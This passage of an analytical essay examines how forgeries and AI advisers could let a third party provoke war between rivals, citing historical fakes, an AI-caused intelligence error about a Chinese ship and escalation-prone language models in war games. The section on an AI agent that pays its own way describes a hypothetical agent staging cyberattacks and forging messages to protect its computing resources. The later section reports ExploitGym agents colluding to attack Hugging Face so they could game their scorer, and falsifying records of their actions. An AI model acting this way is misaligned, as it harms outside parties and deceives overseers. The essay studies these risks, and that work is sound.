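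Khawaja Asif, the Pakistani minister, posted the warning on Twitter on 23 December, and the Israeli ministry denied the story the next day. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says that Asif deleted the tweet and the two sides settled the matter. The denial came quickly because Israeli officials already knew what their minister had said.

A third party was very probably involved. In November 2018, Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* linked AWD News to an Iranian operation of more than 70 websites aimed at 15 countries, though Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government ran the sites. Lee Foster, an analyst at the security company FireEye, had linked AWD News to the same operation a month earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel* (2018).

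Nothing in this record shows that the operators wanted a war between Israel and Pakistan. Their sites routinely attacked Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and the story may have been just another hostile article. AWD News had only about 12,000 visitors a month, so it was partly luck that a defence minister took the story seriously. Exposing the lie took a day, but Asif did not learn of the Iranian connection until Reuters contacted him almost two years later, a delay far longer than any nuclear crisis is likely to last.

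### The emir's invented speech

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, hackers who had broken into the website of Qatar's state news agency published inflammatory remarks there, falsely claiming that the country's emir had made them at a military ceremony. The emir had attended but gave no speech, according to Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* (2017). The remarks were bound to anger Qatar's neighbours because they called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas, the Palestinian armed group.

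Qatar says it alerted broadcasters to the hack within 45 minutes, but Saudi outlets kept repeating the remarks. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media, and in early June the Saudi-led group broke off relations with Qatar and closed its borders to it. The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that the quarrel went back years and had erupted in 2013 over Qatar's support for dissidents and Islamist groups.

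American investigators first suspected Russian hackers, according to a CNN report cited in The Week's *U.S. believes hackers planted fake news to trigger Qatar crisis*. If they were right, the hack was close to a catalytic act, in which an outsider set American allies against one another. In July, however, American intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior members of the UAE's government had discussed the plan on 23 May. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. The UAE denied any role.

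Some other evidence supports the later account. Qatar's Government Communications Office says visits to the agency's site from the UAE rose sharply in the hour before the hack, as if people there were expecting the story. Qatari officials also told Quartz, in an article carried by the Qatar Tribune, that the hacker had been in regular contact with someone in the UAE since April. Qatar is not a neutral source, but two Western officials broadly confirmed the Washington Post's account to Quartz.

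If that account is right, no third party was involved, because the UAE was one of the governments in the quarrel. Saudi leaders may have believed the remarks at first, or they may have known of the plan. American officials had suspected that Saudi Arabia, Egypt or both might have taken part. Either way, the prompt correction did not prevent the rupture. Better detection would hardly have helped, since a government that wants a pretext is unlikely to change course when shown that the pretext is false.

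### What an AI adviser adds and removes

A competent adviser would probably have caught the AWD News story in seconds, because the name of Israel's defence minister was easy to check. It could also catch many other poor fakes. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people shared a picture of a huge crater as evidence of an Iranian strike. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that the picture came from an art account and predated the war. Videos that supposedly showed Pakistan sending 750 ballistic missiles to Iran included trucks without drivers. A system that compares new pictures with old ones and looks for such errors can greatly help a tired analyst.

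The same system can also remove clues that a story is fake. An official who opened the AWD News page could have noticed the misnamed minister and the contradiction under the headline. A one-line summary ("Israel threatens nuclear strike if Pakistan enters Syria") omits both errors and presents the threat in clear, official-sounding prose.

**Repetition** can also make one false report look like several. In Qatar the false remarks appeared on the agency's website, on its Twitter feed and in a video on its YouTube channel, all through the same breach. An AI adviser that counts matching reports could treat them as confirmation. A human analyst can make the same mistake, and Roosevelt's officials faced a similar problem because one British office supplied so much of what Donovan sent to the president. The remedy is to trace each report to its origin, but public copies of a story often leave that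 out.

Disagreement may also disappear. Berle doubted the British material because he knew how active British intelligence was in Latin America, and he suspected the source more than the map. An adviser that merges every department's view into one assessment could leave out doubts like his, although its designers could equally have it put dissent at the top. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that shared models could cause this loss of varied thinking. If it happens in both rival states, each government becomes easier to deceive, even with two different forgeries.

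A shared weakness matters most when officials use the adviser to decide whether an item is genuine. A forger could then test many versions on a public model and hope that one that passes there will also pass both governments' checks. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, whether models came from the same family made little difference to whether they shared mistakes about false statements. But those statements were not forgeries, and nobody had selected them to fool a particular model.

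A model that scores highly at spotting synthetic pictures could still misjudge evidence, because whether a picture is synthetic does not determine whether it is false. A real photograph of an old explosion becomes false evidence when somebody gives it a new date, while a blurred satellite image sharpened with AI may show a real missile. Forged text is harder still to detect, since a good imitation of an official order may contain the same sorts of words as a real one. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the order, who sent it and how it reached the analyst. A model that receives only the text has none of this information.

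Retrieval makes the problem worse because designers build these systems to answer from the documents they are given. That normally makes the systems less likely to invent facts, but it also means that a false document can shape the answer. A useful experiment would put the same forged order into a bundle of genuine reports, give the bundle to models from several families, and count how often they all relied on the forgery. It would also have to include genuine orders, since a model could get a perfect score on forgeries by rejecting everything.

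### Fakes in recent wars

Combatants and their supporters produce most of the fakes in these wars. Examples from outsiders are harder to find, and none of the cases described here was the work of a third party trying to start a war between others. The crater and missile videos circulated during a war in which both sides had strong reasons to exaggerate. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, published and soon deleted a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, studied an influence operation around the same war and concluded that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible.

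Another falsehood spread quickly in May 2025, during fighting between two nuclear powers, India and Pakistan. Several Indian news channels reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi, which it had not. The error came from journalists on one side of the conflict and required no sophisticated forgery. Pakistani leaders could find out at once whether their largest port was under attack.

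A case reported in 2026 looks more like the work of a third party. The Express Tribune's *Coordinated disinformation campaign using fake Iranian accounts targets Pakistan* (2026) describes social media accounts with names such as "Iran TV" that portrayed Pakistan as an ally of the West against Iran. An investigation linked them to operators in India and Afghanistan, who apparently hoped to create distrust between Pakistan and Iran. The report comes from a Pakistani newspaper, and Pakistan has its own quarrels with India and Afghanistan. If the report is accurate, people are already impersonating one state to turn another against it, but they are using social media posts rather than forged military evidence, and they aim to cause suspicion rather than war.

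War also helps forgers. Khan and Dad (2026), in *Disinformation in Warfare in the Age of AI and Synthetic Media*, observe that the United States, Israel and Iran fought where censorship was already common, so reliable information was often scarce. Planted web pages do best in such a shortage. A false report is also more believable when it resembles something that could happen. Iran International cites a fabricated report of an attack on Fordow, an Iranian nuclear site. Such a report would have been plausible in June 2025, because American bombers did attack Fordow that month.

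Even a crude fake can be convincing if it shows people what they already expect. The Modern War Institute version of Johnson's argument cites research suggesting that whether the public accepts a fabrication depends more on existing beliefs than on gullibility. It also gives the example of a 2017 video, shared on Russian social media, that supposedly showed an American B-52 dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. In a crisis, leaders on both sides already expect the worst of each other, so a forger can tailor the evidence to what they expect.

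### Faster checks and wider doubt

In an August 2026 speech in Honolulu, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were weakening military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). He said his own staff had played AI pranks on him that outsiders probably couldn't have distinguished from the real thing. He was mainly concerned that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the United States to unite its partners against an attack. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect".

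Bradley also described the benefits of AI, which lets analysts quickly combine intelligence from many sources. He credited this kind of close coordination with the rescue of an American pilot from behind enemy lines in April. An intelligence official described a shared picture that draws on dozens of data sources or more and updates every 15 minutes. A forger would have to make a fake agree with many of those sources or break into the systems that collect the data. Bradley said that the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents, but War on the Rocks predicts that such agents will turn the public internet into a "hall of mirrors".

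Faster checking gives a forgery less time to do damage, and it would help most when leaders want the truth and still have time to act on it. Leaders did want the truth when Israel issued its denial in 2016. Qatar's correction took less than an hour but failed because some of its audience did not want to accept it. In a missile crisis, 45 minutes might be too long even for leaders who wanted the truth.

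Widespread knowledge of forgery gives some protection, because leaders who expect fakes will react less strongly to an alarming picture. In an example with invented figures, A's leaders put the chance of an attack by B at 10 per cent, then see a picture of B's missile launchers leaving their base. The launchers would move 80 per cent of the time before an attack and 20 per cent otherwise. If the leaders trust the picture, their estimate should rise to about 31 per cent by Bayes's rule.

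Now suppose the leaders believe that, when the launchers have not moved, somebody would fake such a picture half the time. The chance of seeing the picture becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent, if B means to attack, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent, if it doesn't. Seeing the picture then raises their estimate that B means to attack to only about 14 per cent. With the same 25 per cent threshold, they would strike in the previous case but wait in this one.

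Doubt weakens reassurance in the same way. Suppose other evidence that A's leaders trust has put their estimate at 31 per cent, and B then shares pictures of its launchers at rest. If A's leaders trusted the pictures, their estimate would fall back to 10 per cent. If they thought B would fake such pictures half the time when its launchers were out, it would fall only to about 23 per cent, barely below the threshold. Scepticism about digital evidence therefore makes war less likely when the alarm is digital, but can make it more likely when the alarm comes from a trusted source and the reassurance is digital.

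An adviser that looks for forgeries can add to this problem by rejecting genuine evidence. If ten of 1,000 items are forged, an adviser that catches 90 per cent of forgeries but also flags 5 per cent of genuine items will flag nine forgeries and about 50 genuine items. Officials may then ignore its warnings or discard reports they need. If the two rivals' advisers raise the same false alarms, both could reject the one genuine recording that would have shown each government what had happened.

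Americans faced this kind of doubt in 1917. British codebreakers had intercepted a telegram from Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, offering Mexico an alliance and the return of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States went to war with Germany. Britain gave the telegram to Washington but lied about how it had obtained it. When newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March, many Americans thought it was a forgery, which was reasonable because Britain plainly wanted them in the war. The National Interest notes that the doubts faded two days later, when Zimmermann confirmed that he had sent it.

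A state with something to hide can call true evidence a deepfake, and AI makes that excuse easier to believe. The Soufan Center (2026), a research organisation in New York, warns that people may stop believing any source at all, and that some adversaries regard this as a goal in itself. An instigator could therefore benefit even from forgeries that nobody believes. If both governments had learned from earlier fakes to distrust recordings, they might reject a genuine one that showed who had really carried out an attack.

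## From a misled adviser to a military decision

An AI adviser's wrong answer must pass through several people before it can lead to the use of force. An analyst accepts the answer and writes it into a report, the report circulates, senior officials review it, and a commander or political leader gives an order. Schelling's point that decisions cause war applies at each step, because any of these people can stop the process by asking where the claim came from. According to CNN, American forces were already preparing an armed operation in 2026 before anyone asked where the claim behind it came from.

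### The Chinese ship

The operation was the planned interception of the Chinese ship that Ruberry mentions. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military had falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

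Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of how this happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (from intercepted communications) and got the cargo wrong. With a second use of AI, the analyst put this answer into the usual format for intelligence reports.

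Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had made a mistake. They called off the boarding, and the ship sailed on. CNN credits the officials with finding the mistake, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst.

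The story comes from four unnamed people. Two of them told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third person said that aircraft were in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to questions either. These accounts contain no official confirmation or denial.

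One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, takes a similar view and complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger between nuclear powers. An earlier case suggests a more cautious reading. In 1993, American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the two countries came nowhere near war. However, China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding during a war would have been much more dangerous.

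The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI, but it now seems to take little work. One analyst with a chatbot could combine secret and public sources, reach a conclusion and produce a finished report. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

The chatbot in the 2026 incident made its error without any known deception or third-party involvement, and only the American side was misled. The case therefore supports only one of the six premises, that officials act on a false answer before anybody finds the error. It supports that premise only in part, because officials found this error before using force. The case provides no evidence on whether two rivals' advisers would fail together.

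There is some evidence that opposing sides in a war have used the same company's models. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude models against Iran. Schuler also describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to gather information on American naval forces and build targeting material. But nothing in that account shows that Iranian commanders consulted Claude about American intentions, which two-sided provocation would require.

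### Where somebody could have stopped the error

The table follows the false claim from the analyst to the operation and gives a check that could have caught it at each step.

| Step | What happened to the claim | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The analyst accepted the chatbot's identification of the cargo | Comparing the answer with the manifest data and the intercepts |
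| Report | AI put the claim into the standard format | Marking which statements came from a model and what evidence supported them |
| Circulation | The report spread within the military | Asking a second team to identify the cargo from its own sources |
| Senior review | Commanders treated the report as accurate and began to plan | Asking who had identified the cargo, and how |
| Order | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | Re-examining the evidence before using force, which is what stopped the operation |

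The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An answer in a chat window looks provisional, and the reader knows an AI produced it. Schuler writes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers normally have good reason to trust such a product, since a trained person has usually weighed the sources.

Extra reviewers add little protection if they all see the same polished page. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four people who handle a false report has a 30 per cent chance of missing the error. If their judgements are independent, all four will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). Now suppose that everybody misses the fifth of false reports that contain nothing suspicious, and that each person independently misses 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer still misses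 30 per cent overall, but all four now miss the error about 20 per cent of the time. A fifth reviewer would hardly change that figure by reading the same page, but might lower it by opening the original intercepts.

An American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 after this kind of failure. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his officers had used a flawed method to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military and intelligence databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's correct location, so checking the target against them gave false reassurance. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and badly damaged US-Chinese relations but did not lead to war.

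Sometimes the correct information exists but does not reach the people who need it. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which found that the two main failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange information. The reported cause was not an AI error. But a human check is useless if its result doesn't reach whoever gives the order, and the result of the check on the Chinese ship arrived only just in time.

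Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that intelligence services must keep up their traditional practice of checking information against several sources. The advice is sound, but a chatbot can make it harder to follow. The chatbot in this case had already merged public and secret material, so a reader could easily have assumed that several sources independently pointed to nuclear components. The case also weakens the hope that access to secret records will protect an adviser from false stories, because the chatbot had signals intelligence and still gave the wrong answer.

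A forged manifest would probably have been harder to catch than this mistake, because officials who checked the original intelligence would have found a document that matched the report. But an instigator would have had to get the forgery into the analyst's source material, whereas the chatbot made its error without outside help.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. An official who missed a forgery because the adviser had not flagged it would be making the second kind of mistake. The analyst's acceptance of the chatbot's answer looks like the first kind, but CNN did not report what the analyst was thinking, and a tired analyst might have accepted a colleague's mistake just as readily.

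Much of the experimental evidence about excessive trust in automated advice comes from civilian work such as aviation and medicine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers and officials behave the same way, a government that gives AI to large numbers of people after a short course may be creating the users most likely to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and professionals who must answer for their mistakes may be more careful.

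In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, applies this pattern to armed forces. She cites experiments with young teachers and inexperienced investors in which the least skilled were the most overconfident about AI. She expects young military personnel to be less likely to challenge a system's errors, and new political leaders without military experience to put too much faith in assessments that predict an easy victory. In her view, requiring human control does not help much if the human does not understand how uncertain the machine's answer is.

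Nicholas Clark, a statistician and former intelligence officer with special operations units, wrote a commentary on this danger in August 2025, before the ship incident (Clark (2025), in *The Dangers of Overreliance*). The Pentagon has since pressed ahead with AI. In a January 2026 memo announcing its AI strategy, which the Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN, it promised to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". CNN found that different organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

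Experienced people sometimes overrule a machine when the stakes are high. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more than five. An instigator would try to supply a warning that matched what the people assessing it already expected an attack to look like.

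### Language models in simulated crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also tested whether language models in charge of countries would start wars. In their early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), copies of a model acted as the governments of eight fictional nations. They repeated the game with five models, starting from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so no sensible ministry would use it as an adviser.

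Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much more capable models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as the players in *AI Arms and Influence*, the study in which models misread their opponents' accidents. Better reasoning evidently did not make them peaceful, since according to AI Frontiers they turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Payne found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and that no model chose to give way, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

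If these tendencies carry over to advice, they could matter more for two-sided provocation than whether both advisers are built on the same model. The models came from three competing companies, and all of them were willing to escalate. Two unrelated advisers might therefore both recommend a show of force in response to the same planted warning, even if neither misread the evidence.

But playing a leader is different from advising one. The models in these games had to choose an action every turn, with no officials to object and no real people at risk. An adviser might set out several options, and the minister might reject the most violent. Changing the instructions can also change how a model behaves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's war game substantially reduced escalation. A ministry could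 make similar changes, although its rival might not.

Neither Rivera's games nor Payne's included an outsider who planted false evidence. The accidents in Payne's games come closest, because no player chose them. A test of the whole argument would need two teams of officials, each with its own AI adviser, and a third team that could plant a single forgery for both advisers to find. The organisers would also have to run the game with unrelated advisers and with no advisers, to tell whether a war resulted from the shared weakness, the use of AI or a good forgery.

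### Would leaders act on the advice?

In AI Frontiers' article, Peter Singer, a scholar of military technology, says he thinks it very unlikely that any political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a nuclear launch. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. Singer thinks this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered giving AI that authority anyway.

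Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Armies want AI to find moving targets in long conventional campaigns, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so a leader who proposed to rely on it for nuclear war would suffer serious political damage.

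This argument is persuasive about machines that make decisions, but weaker about an adviser that misleads the people who decide. An instigator would plant evidence that confirmed what leaders already feared, so they would not have to go against their own judgement. They may not know that AI was involved. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had a report that looked like any other, so a general distrust of chatbots could not protect them.

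Singer accepts much of this, since he too worries that AI adds to misperception. He notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, and that participants in recent Chinese war games practised ways to "break intelligence" by distorting what the enemy's AI perceives.

Doubt about who carried out an attack may also slow the response. In a 2023 survey experiment, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin found that public support for retaliation depended mainly on how certain the attribution was and when it came, rather than on the scale of the attack. If officials react as the public does, they should call for an investigation of an unexplained explosion or intrusion before they call for retaliation. But they will do so only if they know that the attribution is uncertain. They may not know this if an adviser presents a weak suspicion as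 a confident finding, and in a crisis they may accept little proof against the obvious suspect. A government that fears a second, larger attack within the hour may also feel that it cannot wait to learn who carried out the first.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI is dangerous because of how it affects leaders. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin wrote the work on cyber conflict that Johnson cites for the double-sided attack. They warn that AI can magnify leaders' mental blind spots, speed up escalation and swamp leaders with information during a crisis. Each of these would help an instigator, since leaders who are short of time and flooded with reports are less likely to trace any one report to its source.

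According to Singer, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and weigh a response, and he expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons to cut this to less than ten. He adds that people under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the early days, and leaders had time to reject them. The check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship might have been impossible in the time available for a nuclear decision.

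*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on AI systems in nuclear command, disputes the assumption that AI improves decisions. It argues that such systems may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. Like Slovic and Lin's argument, this one describes a plausible mechanism, but it does not establish how often leaders would give in to the pressure.

War games with human players test behaviour more directly, and their results do not fully support either side. Schneider describes a game in which players were on the brink of nuclear war and had no clear way to calm the crisis or defeat the enemy. Some received a new cyber tool for attacking the enemy's nuclear command and communications. They were told that nobody knew how widely the tool would work or for how long, but they disregarded this uncertainty. Overestimating such tools made first strikes on nuclear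 arsenals more likely, and players with little nuclear expertise were the most inclined to use the tool and attack those arsenals.

The full study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, involved 580 players. It also examined teams that feared their own nuclear command was vulnerable to a cyberattack. This fear was less dangerous than overconfidence. It gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, though it encouraged them to automate their response or delegate authority to subordinates in advance. This finding fits poorly with the theory of catalytic war, which relies on frightened leaders striking before it is too late.

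An AI adviser could produce overconfidence of this kind. Schneider points out that many AI systems understate how uncertain their recommendations are. If a planted document led an adviser to report, without qualification, that the enemy's missiles were exposed for the next two hours, that report might push leaders toward a strike more than a vague warning of attack would. But the players in Schneider's game were vulnerable without being convinced that an attack was coming, so the result doesn't show how leaders would respond to a false warning they fully believed.

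Most decisions in a crisis are also much smaller than a nuclear launch. Commanders well below the head of government can send up aircraft or put a unit on alert, acting on reports that the head of government has not read. Singer's argument about leaders who guard their power hardly applies to these commanders. If an instigator plans for a forged order to alarm one government and for that government's alert to alarm the other, decisions at this level are enough to start the sequence. American aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the report about the Chinese ship was false. If Chinese forces had been watching and had moved to protect the ship, correcting the report in Washington would not by itself have recalled the Chinese forces.

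## Who would provoke both sides, and could they stay hidden?

Panda observes that writers on catalytic war have almost always assumed the third party would be a small nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group, and he adds an AI agent that acts for itself. How long an instigator must stay hidden depends on what it wants. A terrorist group that wants a war has to deceive the two governments only until the fighting starts, but a state that wants to survive must also stay hidden afterwards, perhaps for decades.

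| Instigator | What it might gain | What it could use | What exposure would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Two weakened or distracted competitors | Professional spies, forgers and hackers | Retaliation by one or both victims |
| Ally in danger | A patron's forces on its side | Trusted channels to the patron | The alliance itself |
| Terrorist group | Revenge, or relief from an army that is fighting it | Planted stories, forged recordings, perhaps a real attack | Little that it isn't already risking |
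| AI agent | Money, computing power or freedom from interference | Tireless online activity and hired helpers | The computers it runs on |

### States with something to gain

The usual objection is that a nuclear war between great powers would ruin everybody, including the state that provoked it. During the Cold War, some Americans feared that China would fire missiles from submarines and let the superpowers destroy each other. Acton calls those fears absurd because such a war would have harmed China even as a bystander, and he thinks this is even more true today.

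A third state might want to provoke a crisis that stops short of war. Two rivals threatening each other have fewer ships and less attention to spare for the instigator, and they may abandon an agreement it dislikes. But once the deception works, the instigator no longer controls what happens. Suppose it would gain 1 unit of value from such a crisis but lose 500 if the crisis became a great-power war. The plan is worthwhile only if the chance of that war is below about 1 in 500, and few governments could be confident that the risk is that low.

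Provoking both sides is also a poor way to cause a quarrel without a war, because it leaves neither government calm enough to reassure the other. An instigator with this limited aim should therefore prefer to mislead only one side.

Like Kahn's desperate nation, an ally in danger has more reason to take the risk. However, it needs to mislead only its patron, as Britain tried to do with the forged map of South America. It also tends to border the enemy, so it could easily become the battlefield. It usually wants enough support to make the enemy stop.

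This could happen in many places. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan's war, with Russian and American naval forces operating near each other. The paper finds that no smaller conflict grew into a great-power war during the Cold War, and attributes this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded. That management depended on direct communication and on having hours to decide.

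A state can also provoke a war without wanting one, and Acton finds this more plausible than a deliberate plot. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into the systems that control American nuclear forces. If the United States discovered an intruder's software there during a crisis with one of them, it might blame that country for another's spying. The objection about motive would not apply, because the spying state wanted only information. Acton leaves open how strongly the United States would react. It might hold back if it doubted who was responsible, but it could also see the intrusion as the first step in an all-out attack on its nuclear forces.

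### Groups with no capital to lose

Threats of retaliation deter terrorist groups less than they deter states. Acton thinks a nihilistic group might even try to set off another country's nuclear weapons, which states are unlikely to attempt, though it is unclear whether a group could acquire the skills. Planting false reports takes much less skill. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* predicts that AI help with planning will probably make terrorist attacks more frequent and more successful, while physical obstacles continue to limit their severity. A group that planted false reports would avoid many of those obstacles.

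Most groups would still suffer from a great-power war. A group that hopes to govern a territory needs the land and its people to survive, so it would gain more from a border crisis that draws an army away from the group's bases. Only a group that wants destruction for its own sake would be indifferent to the consequences. Secrecy is also difficult for groups that depend on publicity, because claiming credit too early would alert both governments to the deception.

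### An AI agent that pays its own way

Panda's agent would be hard to switch off because it would not depend on one developer's computers. It might pay its bills by doing small jobs online, or by stealing from badly protected banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The danger is that a crisis could help it reach ordinary goals, such as getting more computing power or outdoing other agents. Panda does not assume that it would want a nuclear war, and he says that a reasonably well-aligned agent should not.

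His scenarios include more than the false analyst who reports that warheads have moved. The agent might pay criminals or a militia to start violence on a disputed border between two nuclear powers. It might break into poorly protected communications and forge messages from one government to the other, to inflame a crisis or calm it. It might also create conditions in which allies call on a nuclear power to defend them as promised.

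The agent's motive is clearest when two nuclear powers are competing to regulate advanced AI and the computers that run it. If their rules threatened the machines it relied on, it might stage a cyberattack on one government and blame the other. Discovering the agent might not end the danger, because frightened leaders without firm proof could decide that it belonged to their enemy.

Panda offers all this as a thought experiment, though he writes that such an agent is probably getting closer. He says the plausibility of each scenario depends on assumptions about alignment and infrastructure. The objection about great-power war applies here too, because an agent that needs data centres and electricity would probably lose both in such a war. Unless poor reasoning led it to miss this risk, the agent would want the two governments to quarrel without fighting, and it would face the same problem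 as a state in controlling the quarrel.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked an outside organisation for a purpose no person had given them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and some of them found an unintended way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

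The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their exercises, an ordinary goal of the kind Panda has in mind. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on an impossible one often looked for a way to cheat. They hoped Hugging Face held clues to how the automatic scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of those on the message board joined in anyway. Some handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own exercise to collect information for the group. They also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though every case it noticed was a small and obvious test.

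The attack supports two of Panda's assumptions: that agents may harm an uninvolved party while pursuing an ordinary goal, and that hundreds of them can cooperate for days without a human organiser. It does not support the idea that agents can sustain themselves. They ran on budgets that OpenAI had set, many stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

The agents were also partly prompted to act. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, and agents that joined late may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR did not examine whether they would have done more serious harm. It relied heavily on AI agents for its analysis, and says those agents made errors. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary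 under the same title that the agents in the attack only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Panda's false analyst, by contrast, would have to deceive people for months or years.

### How suspicion moves between suspects

An instigator's chance of staying hidden depends partly on who else might have done it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this with one government, the defender, and several possible attackers. At most one attacker has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender sees imperfect evidence, such as the route of an intrusion or the style of its code, and decides whether to retaliate against anyone. The defender gains by punishing the culprit and loses by punishing somebody innocent.

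Suppose there are three suspects, X, Y and Z. Let a be the chance that a suspect attacked and t the chance that its attack would leave the trace the defender has found. The label 0 stands for no attack at all, since a false alarm can leave the same trace. By Bayes's rule,

chance that Y did it = a(Y)t(Y) / [a(X)t(X) + a(Y)t(Y) + a(Z)t(Z) + a(0)t(0)].

The table uses invented figures for a trace that looks most like Y's work. At first all three suspects attack equally often. Then X becomes three times as aggressive, and nothing else about the suspects changes.

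| Explanation | Chance of leaving this trace | Chance of an attack, before | Defender's belief, before | Chance of an attack, after | Defender's belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.3 | 40% |
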